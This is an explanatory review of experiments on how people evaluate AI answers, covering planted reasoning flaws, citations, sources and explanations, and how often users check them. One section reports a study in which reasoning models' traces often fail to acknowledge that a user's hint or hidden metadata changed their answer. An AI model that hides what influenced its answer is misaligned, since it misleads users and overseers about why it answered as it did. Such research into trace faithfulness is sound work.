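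Some participants hardly used the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 who could open it looked at both sides every time. The kind of evidence probably mattered as well. The same person can have a university degree, which suggests a high income, and work part-time, which suggests the opposite. The two lists could both be accurate, and participants still had the hard task of weighing them. Kornowicz cites an earlier experiment on house prices in which a similar system did improve decisions, so the result may depend on the task or on how the evidence is presented.

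### Do readers notice a flaw in the reasoning?

A person can reject a wrong answer without finding the faulty step, or find a faulty step and still think the answer is right. Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) therefore planted flaws in an AI's reasoning and asked people whether they saw any. They used 400 moral situations, each with a picture and a short description. The AI reasoned step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable.

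The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, making one step contradict another, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Each of 800 participants saw one case and said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Flaw in the reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
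|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of readers noticed contradictions and made-up content, but most did not notice a missing step. That is understandable, because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to object to. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the steps may have been so obvious that readers filled them in without thinking. Still, in the reasoning they examined from six AI models that can interpret images, missing steps were by far the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of cases.

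People would probably notice fewer flaws outside the experiment. The researchers asked every participant whether the reasoning contained an error, which gave them a reason to look for one. Chatbot users are not normally asked this question.

Participants who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read flawless reasoning. Those who noticed a flaw gave lower ratings, with trust at 1.99 compared with 3.12 among those who missed it. Park and colleagues caution that their results don't show that people stop checking the reasoning once they like the verdict, and their breakdown by verdict suggests a somewhat different explanation.

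For each situation, they had prepared one version with the verdict that the dataset's human annotators had given and one with the opposite verdict. The percentages below are the shares of participants who reported an error:

| | No flaw | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the annotators' | 4% | 31% | 55% | 51% |
| Verdict contradicts the annotators' | 27% | 48% | 82% | 78% |

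People reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the annotators', even if the reasoning was flawless. When the verdict matched the annotators', people reported errors 27, 51 and 47 points more often for the three flaws than for flawless reasoning. When it contradicted theirs, the differences were nearly the same, at 21, 55 and 51 points. An objectionable verdict seems to have made people more suspicious of the reasoning without making them much better at telling whether it was sound. If so, a wrong answer that looks plausible is hard to catch both because it looks right and because it gives the user less reason to suspect the steps that led to it.

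Participants also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. Park and colleagues worded some of the reasoning tentatively, using words like "might" and "perhaps", and some confidently, using words like "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the tentative versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Average agreement and trust hardly changed, so a study that measured only trust would have missed this effect. The error-reporting percentages appear to include reasoning with no errors, so the confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports.

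A clearer layout might make flaws in a model's reasoning easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 participants, using reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They planted one error in some of the reasoning traces and asked participants to find it.

Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms about sound reasoning, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were not very willing to check it. The error-finding task used only nine problems, so the ranking of formats may not hold elsewhere. Still, a developer who chose a format by asking users which one they liked could easily pick one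 that makes errors harder to find. Similarly, Palod and colleagues' participants gave their best ratings to the justifications, which led them to accept wrong answers most often.

### What a reasoning trace can leave out

In all of these experiments, the reasoning is an argument for the reader to check. But if users take a trace as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, it can mislead them by leaving out an influence, even when every step is correct. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer.

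Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether models' reasoning traces acknowledge what influenced their answers. He gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. One kind suggested that the user favoured a particular answer, and another hid the apparent answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence.

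In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints about the user's preferred answer, the share was 53.9% across all the models. Young also cites a 2025 experiment that found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, the model whose traces Palod and colleagues showed to their participants.

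These rates are approximate because deciding whether a trace acknowledges a hint takes some judgment. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 points. The rates also come from cases in which someone deliberately planted a misleading influence, so they don't show how often traces leave out something important in ordinary use.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of raw traces. A summary might omit the hint, and the user would have no way to know.

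Suppose a user asks, "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930, didn't it?" The tool agrees, and its trace covers the construction schedule without mentioning the user's guess. The guess may still have determined the answer, and reading the trace more carefully won't reveal this because the trace contains no evidence of it.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful as a justification. If it contains a complete and correct solution to an integral, the answer is right however the model reached it. But many questions have no such proof, such as which of two treatments has better evidence behind it. A user may then rely on the trace to show that the model weighed only the studies, when the model may also have been influenced by something the trace leaves out. A user who wants to know whether their own suggestion affected the answer would learn more by asking the question again without it, as Young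 did.

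## Do citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer?

Unlike a reasoning trace, a citation can help users catch a mistake that the model's own text would not reveal, but only if they look at the cited page. If people trust an answer more just because it has a link, a link to the wrong page may persuade them as much as a link to the right one.

Two experiments published in 2025 tested this by giving some people faulty or unrelated links. Both collected their data in the spring of 2024.

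### Random links under live answers

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number after the answer, and its web address appeared only if the participant moved the mouse over it. For some people, the numbers led to the top Google results for the text of the answer. For others, they led to pages the site had found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon could cite a page about tax returns.

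People trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them. The reported statistics imply a gain of roughly 0.4 points over the average of 7.73 for answers without citations. Trust did not differ significantly between answers with one citation and answers with five. The gain is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the test treated about 3,040 ratings as independent when they came from only 303 people. Someone who rates one answer generously will probably rate the other nine generously too.

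According to the abstract of Ding and colleagues' paper, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence in the main text is weaker. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which doesn't show whether random citations were better than none. The paper directly compares random citations with no citations only in cases where participants had checked the citations. Those answers scored 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main text gives no similar comparison for random citations that nobody checked, which are the ones most likely to mislead.

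It is also a little odd that random citations did worse than relevant ones, because the two looked the same until a participant moved the mouse over the number. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Perhaps those few checks had a large effect. Of the participants who saw citations, 42% checked at least one, and finding an unrelated address may have made some of them warier of later answers. The two groups may also have differed by chance.

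Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, which the abstract describes as a "decrease in trust when participants checked the citations". But participants chose when to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. Ding and colleagues had predicted that people would check more when they trusted less, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. Their statistical model also uses trust to predict checking. A vague answer to a hard question could also lower the rating and prompt a check, without either causing the other.

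Measuring how checking affects trust would require an experiment that randomly assigns which answers people must check. It would also need a stricter definition of checking, because here people only had to see a web address, not open the page.

### One bad link per answer

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment and kept the text of the answers fixed. They showed 4,927 people in the United States Google's AI-written answers to nine queries. Five queries were about political disputes, such as gun control, and four were about other public issues, such as how often adults need vaccines.

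One group saw the answers labelled as AI, without links. Another saw the same words presented as an ordinary search result. Each of the other four groups saw the AI-labelled answers with one addition: links to references, colours showing whether Google had found support for a statement (uncertainty highlighting), a general explanation of how AI search works, or the percentage of users who had found such information helpful (social feedback).

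Participants rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those for the plain AI-labelled answers.

| | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
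| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Text on how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Social feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |

References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.07 standard deviations by a rough calculation. The effect was small but probably real. Li and Aral's main analysis makes it look almost certain, but each person rated nine answers, so the analysis has the same problem as Ding and colleagues' test. As a check, Li and Aral reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference, which gave p = 0.03 for trust and p = 0.04 for sharing. By the same check, the ordinary-search label had no clear effect on trust (p = 0.27), although it did make people more willing to share the text.

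Li and Aral tested whether the quality of the references mattered by replacing one link with a faulty one in each of seven of the nine answers. People trusted the altered versions 0.02 points less than the originals and were 0.01 points less willing to share them. Neither difference is significant, and Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust whether or not they are valid.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It changed only one link per answer. In five of the seven answers, that link was broken, which people could discover only by clicking. In the other two, it led to an irrelevant page, which is the case that matters most here. For those two answers, the margin of error on the trust score is about 0.13 points either way, more than the whole increase in trust from having references. People evidently didn't react strongly to one bad link, but an irrelevant link could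 have cancelled that increase without the experiment detecting it.

Google's answer on government policies to fight inflation wrongly included cutting taxes and raising public spending, which are ways to fight deflation. One of its references was an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of their comparison between sound and faulty links because its original references were already faulty, as were those for the answer on vaccines. Yet this partly wrong answer was one of only three, out of nine, for which references significantly raised trust. This is a single case, though, and the effect was not significant for the equally flawed vaccine answer.

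References raised trust more among people without a college degree, people who had not worked in technology, and Democrats. Li and Aral describe these groups as more vulnerable. But the same groups also trusted AI-written answers less than their counterparts did, so references may mainly have reassured people who were already more sceptical. In their conclusion, Li and Aral also include people with little experience of AI, but they found no significant difference by how often people used it.

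### Colours and invented percentages

The highlighting lowered trust more than the references raised it. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange, and people trusted the orange-only versions 0.34 points less. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the drop in trust came from the orange-only answers.

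That is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. No group saw only green marks, so the experiment can't show the effect of a high-confidence mark by itself. Lower trust may also have been the right response to the orange marks, since Li and Aral put them on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online.

Social feedback appears to have no effect in the table because the table combines high and low percentages, which had opposite effects. The percentages were random numbers, either between 65 and 95 or between 5 and 35. People trusted answers with low percentages 0.21 points less than answers with high ones. If we again assume an even split, a high percentage raised trust by about 0.12 points compared with no percentage, so an invented popularity figure raised trust at least as much as references did.

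The general text on how AI search works, which covered Google's safeguards against errors and the system's limitations, had no detectable effect overall. But people who had never used generative AI gave higher ratings after reading it, even though it contained no information about whether any particular answer was right.

### What the ratings leave open

Neither experiment measured whether people ended up with a wrong belief. Participants rated answers but never had to give one, so we cannot calculate how often they accepted right and wrong answers, or how well they told the two apart. Ding and colleagues' participants asked whatever questions they liked, and the analysis did not separate ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Aral's participants could rate an answer on gun control higher because it had links without changing their minds about gun control.

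Willingness to share is closer to an action, and Li and Aral cite earlier research in which people's stated willingness to share political articles matched what people shared on Twitter. They also report that participants who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, and suggest that these participants may have read less critically. But each additional point of trust went with only about one second less, on pages where people typically spent around 50 seconds, and trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time spent.

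Higher trust is sometimes reasonable. A relevant link lets users check the answer, which is a modest reason to trust it more even before they click.

### A link as a sign that someone has checked

People probably trust answers with citations more because they take a citation as a sign that someone has checked the claim. This is usually a sensible assumption about human authors, who know that readers may look up a cited page and risk embarrassment if the page says something else. But a language model can produce a claim and a link without anyone having checked that the linked page supports the claim.

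In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people at a London university to think aloud while they used Microsoft's Copilot to look up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. On factual matters, participants tended to trust citations regardless of which website they pointed to. Seeing a citation was usually enough to make them feel they didn't need to investigate further, especially if the answer sounded plausible.

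One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. Copilot cited a British site with "thyme" in its address, and the participant considered the site reliable because of the type of address and a connection to the National Health Service. The participant didn't notice that the site offered training in how to talk to people in distress, and that "thyme" was part of a mnemonic, until the interviewer asked what the site was about. The participant still thought the answer was correct because it seemed logical, but began to wonder whether it was true.

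An interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) described the same assumption, saying that a link makes it seem as if the chatbot "went in and did research".

Interviews like these show how the assumption works but not how common it is. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger group, with over 12,000 votes from a website where users typed a request, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems, and chose the one they preferred. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations, but they also tended to prefer answers with more irrelevant ones, almost as strongly (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). The number of contradicting citations made no significant difference.

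Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Systems that cite more pages may also write better answers, and users may vote for an answer because it is clear or thorough without believing all of it. But if users routinely read the cited pages and cared whether they supported the answer, irrelevant citations should not have correlated with success almost as strongly as supporting ones.

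It is less clear whether people respond to the presence of citations or to their number. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, one citation raised trust about as much as five, perhaps because a single link is enough to suggest that someone has checked. In Miroyan and colleagues' study, users preferred answers with more citations, but they were comparing two answers side by side, which may have made the longer list look more impressive.

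### When people do look at the source

People don't give sources the same weight for every question. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw each pair again with an accurate explanation attached to each answer, such as a list of supporting passages or a statement that the answer had no traceable source. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the explanations and in 165 with them.

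The workers' comments suggest that source attribution mattered for factual and technical questions, where missing citations could count heavily against an answer, but that they largely ignored it for subjective ones. One worker wrote that sources "are not needed for subjective questions". This is plausible, but the evidence is free-text comments, and six workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Li and Aral's results don't fit this pattern. References significantly raised trust in an answer about civilian oversight of the police, a contested political question, but not in an answer about vaccine schedules, which was among their most factual queries.

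In Łajewska and Balog's experiment, the better answers had supporting passages, and workers could tell from the explanations when a weaker answer had none. Workers could therefore have chosen well by favouring answers with sources. That habit is much less useful when a tool attaches links to every answer, whether or not the links support it.

A small pilot experiment suggests that people are less likely to accept an answer when they open its source and find that it doesn't match. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people quiz questions and a chatbot that was right half the time. Each answer came with a source that either supported it or had nothing to do with it, and participants could click a button to view the source. When they did, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with a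 mismatched one. Across all answers, whether or not participants had viewed the source, they accepted 60% of those with a matching source and 55% of those with a mismatched one.

These figures come from only six people and are hard to reconcile with each other. Together they imply that when participants didn't view the source, they accepted nearly every answer with a mismatched source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although they had little way of knowing whether a source matched. The 16% figure is therefore shaky, though it is plausible that people lose confidence when a source turns out to be irrelevant.

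People who reject an answer because its citation is irrelevant also haven't necessarily recognised an error, because an irrelevant citation removes a reason to believe the answer without showing that it is wrong. Sohn and colleagues made half of the answers correct whether or not the source matched. If participants accepted only 16% of the answers after viewing a mismatched source, they probably rejected most of the correct ones too.

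People may be better at telling right claims from wrong ones when a citation shows them the evidence directly. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses records of website visits. When users move the mouse over a figure in its answer, a panel shows the steps and results behind it. They ran two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, where every claim was correct, participants rated the claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In the second, which included errors, participants rated the wrong claims as less accurate with the citations.

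These experiments still measured ratings, and a short calculation fits into a small panel more easily than the evidence on a web page does. But in these experiments, a citation's effect depended on whether the claim was right. Law and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which ordinary clickable sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

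## Do sources protect users better than explanations do?

Most of the experiments described so far tested explanations or citations on their own, so it is hard to say which helps more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied both in one preregistered experiment. Sources made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made them more willing to agree with the AI. Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

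The researchers recruited 308 people in the United States and gave each of them eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared these responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Every participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each format, so each acceptance rate below is based on 308 judgments.

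ChatGPT wrote the explanations when asked why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The sources were real pages on the subject and mostly gave accurate information, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves, so without sources they had little to check an answer against.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Final accuracy |
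|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. The researchers wrote 32 questions from two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The answer is no, because echidnas also lay eggs. On questions like this, Theta's wrong answer is usually what people already believe. People who would get 40% of the questions right on their own and ignored Theta would match 40% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong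 ones, a discrimination of −20 points.

A negative score here therefore doesn't show that Theta misled anyone. Nobody in the main experiment answered without Theta, so we can't tell how far its bare answers changed people's minds. The comparison between formats is sounder, because the researchers assigned the formats to the questions at random. (One of the 12 questions has a doubtful answer key. The researchers counted it as right that our eyes have more than a million moving parts, although Theta's own explanation concedes that the components may not be moving parts as such.)

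The best-supported finding in the table is that sources affected right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, sources raised discrimination by 16.2 points, mainly because acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. The rise in acceptance of right answers was not significant by itself.

Explanations significantly raised acceptance of right answers, from 67.2% to 78.2% (p = 0.002). Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, which by a rough calculation could be chance. Kim and colleagues did not find that the effect was significantly weaker for wrong answers, so the 6.4-point difference between the two rises could also be chance. The experiment gives no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but its evidence that they did harm is weaker.

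Adding sources to an explanation raised discrimination by only 7.6 points. This does not show that explanations distract people from sources, because the test for such an effect found nothing significant. The difference between sources alone (5.2 points) and sources with an explanation (3.0 points) is also far too small to interpret.

### Should a tool that gives sources also explain its answer?

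Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7. This slightly lowered final accuracy in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong. By the accuracy formula given earlier, adding an explanation raises final accuracy when 6.5 × p exceeds 8.7 × (1 − p), meaning the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Most tools people use are presumably well above that on everyday questions.

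Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the totals would be:

| | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 605 | 78 | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 704 | 83 | 72.1% |
| Sources | 661 | 68 | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 719 | 77 | 74.2% |

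Compared with sources alone, the combination raises final accuracy by five points and lets about nine more errors through. Even an explanation without sources now beats sources without an explanation, although it has the worst record on wrong answers. (Those two break even when the AI is right about 75% of the time.)

The better design depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When the AI is 90% accurate, users of the combined version accept nearly seven additional right answers for every additional wrong one. Sources alone are therefore better if accepting a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

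These totals assume that acceptance rates stay fixed as the AI improves, but users would probably accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. The totals also depend on the questions asked, and most people don't hold a mistaken belief about everything they ask. Each of the two differences behind the 57% figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the break-even point could easily be higher or lower.

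A developer who relied on user ratings would also favor explanations. Participants rated each response's justification for its answer from 1 to 7. Responses with only an explanation averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the ratings didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Responses with only sources scored lower, but participants rated them higher when the answer was right (4.45) than when it was wrong (3.90).

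Participants could also write a follow-up question if they weren't satisfied. After a wrong answer with sources alone, 47.1% did so, compared with 25.6% when the answer also had an explanation. The design with explanations would therefore look better to anyone measuring satisfaction.

### Who opened the sources?

Most of the participants never opened a source. Each had four chances to, and 189 of the 308 took none of them, while 45 people opened at least one page every time. Participants who opened a page did better on the question than those who didn't, especially when Theta was wrong. On wrong answers, they ended up with the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they left the links alone. The table combines responses with and without explanations:

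| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 points |
| Sources shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 points |

Participants decided when to check, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so the last two rows don't show the effect of opening a page. The people who opened one may have been more careful, or already doubtful. They also spent 2.1 minutes on these questions instead of 1.1, and the extra thought may explain some of the benefit.

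The overall figures are another reason to doubt that opening pages explains the whole effect of sources. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, but participants opened a page for only a quarter of those answers. To account for the whole reduction, opening a page would have had to lower acceptance by about 32 points in those cases. Without sources, the people who opened pages would then have accepted about 95% of those wrong answers, which would make them more likely than everyone else to believe wrong answers.

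Chance may have exaggerated the overall reduction. Sources may also help some people who never open them. Theta's links showed their full addresses. When Theta denied that the eye has over a million moving parts, an answer the key marked wrong, one address contained the words "over 2 million working parts". A participant could notice the conflict without leaving the page. A tool that shows only a citation number or a website's logo would remove that clue.

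In a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran first, 16 people answered questions with the real ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant at first judged its answer correct, then found the mistake by checking the sources. This was a nearly ideal case for checking sources, because the error was in a single fact that a web page could supply. Across the study, participants gave the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources.

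### Explanations that contradict themselves

An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Another named skin over lungs as the body part with more water, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

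Several participants wrote afterwards that they had noticed the problem with the Brazilian figures, but participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them. They accepted significantly more, 83.3%, when the explanation was consistent with the wrong answer (p = 0.002), and 73.2% when there was no explanation. The 3.5-point difference between contradictory explanations and no explanation could easily be chance, although the paper's introduction presents contradictory explanations as an improvement on both alternatives.

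The comparison with consistent explanations is also imperfect. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, which occurred in three questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less believable than the other nine regardless of the contradictions. Park and colleagues did plant contradictions, so their experiment is better evidence that readers can notice such flaws, at least when asked to look.

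Kim and colleagues suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions. This might help with the errors it catches, but it would not help with the other nine explanations, which were wrong without contradicting themselves.

### When the source settles the question

The advantage of sources over explanations looks much larger when the source contains everything needed to judge the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw an explanation from a language model.

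Irons and colleagues report overall acceptance and accuracy, from which one can work out roughly how often people accepted right and wrong answers:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33 seconds |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points | 25 seconds |

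People given explanations were by far the worst at catching errors, and the difference was highly significant. But their overall accuracy (80.8%) was not significantly lower than that of people given the full article (85.7%), partly because they accepted nearly every right answer. At these rates, explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than the full article if the AI were right more than about 82% of the time.

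However, the setup put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants were told that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants who trusted it as an independent check made a reasonable mistake. The results show how much damage a one-sided justification can do when it looks like verification, and probably overstate the harm from an explanation that users know is the AI's argument for its own answer.

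The three paragraphs did well because they saved people the work of searching without telling them whether the answer was right. They worked less well for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. People with the paragraphs accepted fewer of those answers than people with the full article did, perhaps because they rejected what they couldn't confirm.

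If people do read the evidence, adding an explanation may do little harm. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the page, and 64% opened both for every claim. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

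| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| With explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| With explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

None of the differences between these groups was significant. People with explanations read less of the evidence (55% to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those without), but they were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations pointed to specific passages in the documents, which may have helped people find the relevant parts. Theta's explanations, by contrast, never mentioned its sources.

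Warren and colleagues didn't include a group without evidence, so their experiment can't show how much the documents helped. The margin of error on the wrong verdicts is about eight points, so the experiment could also have missed a modest harm from explanations. And choosing "do more research" is easier than choosing the opposite answer, which may partly explain why their participants accepted wrong verdicts so much less often than Kim and colleagues' participants did.

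### Can links raise trust and still protect people?

Kim and colleagues found that sources protect users, which seems to conflict with reports by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues that references raise trust even when they are invalid. Much of the conflict arises because the teams measured different things. The earlier experiments collected ratings, while Kim and colleagues measured both ratings and acceptance of the answers. When wrong answers had no explanation, sources raised their rating for good justification from 2.81 to 3.90 but lowered acceptance from 78.2% to 68.2%.

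Sources therefore made wrong answers look better justified on average, but also made people less likely to accept them. These results could both occur if most people glance at the links and are mildly impressed, while a minority find a conflict and change their answer. Ratings alone would not have shown the drop in acceptance.

The quality of the sources also differed. Theta's links led to pages that were generally accurate and relevant, so a user who opened one had a fair chance of finding the truth. Users had no such chance with the random links in Ding and colleagues' study or the broken links in Li and Aral's experiment. Kim and colleagues didn't test bad sources, and they warn that these could make answers look more trustworthy without helping anyone catch a mistake. Their result supports giving people good sources, but it doesn't show that citations in general protect users.

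A relevant source can also mislead people who read it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the passages it cited. Before giving a final answer, they had to judge whether each passage supported the AI. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the AI gave a wrong answer to a doctor who had started with the right one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they found no passage that supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

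These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which passages looked supportive. Doctors who were already starting to agree with the AI may have been more likely to see support in its sources. Perceived support was also often a useful guide. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. But the study made every doctor consider the evidence, which most chatbot users don't do, and reading a passage on the right disease could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

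How easily people can inspect a source matters too. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer on gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots included source icons that people couldn't open, and these didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the answer was. People also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, although one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

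Evidence may help people little if they can open it but not understand it. Law and colleagues tested a chatbot that showed the steps behind its data analysis and a version that showed the underlying program code instead. Participants rated wrong claims as less accurate when they saw the readable steps than when they saw the code. The code could have exposed the same errors, but only to someone able to follow it.

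## How often do users check, and would checking reveal the error?

For a citation to stop someone from believing a wrong answer, the tool has to show a source, and the user has to open it, read the relevant part, notice that it conflicts with the answer and change their mind. If each of these five steps succeeded 70% of the time, citations would catch about 17% of errors. Researchers have mostly measured the steps separately, with different people and different tools, so their figures can't simply be multiplied, but they do show where most of the failures occur.

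### Is there a source to open?

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, taken from two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity running up to 2025. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

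The real gap is probably smaller. Software flagged the appeals to authority by matching phrases, and a small manual audit suggested that about two-thirds of the matches were genuine, which would bring 31.9% down to about 21%. The saved conversations also leave out some of the links that users saw. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity contain a web address, although the search engine routinely cites its sources.

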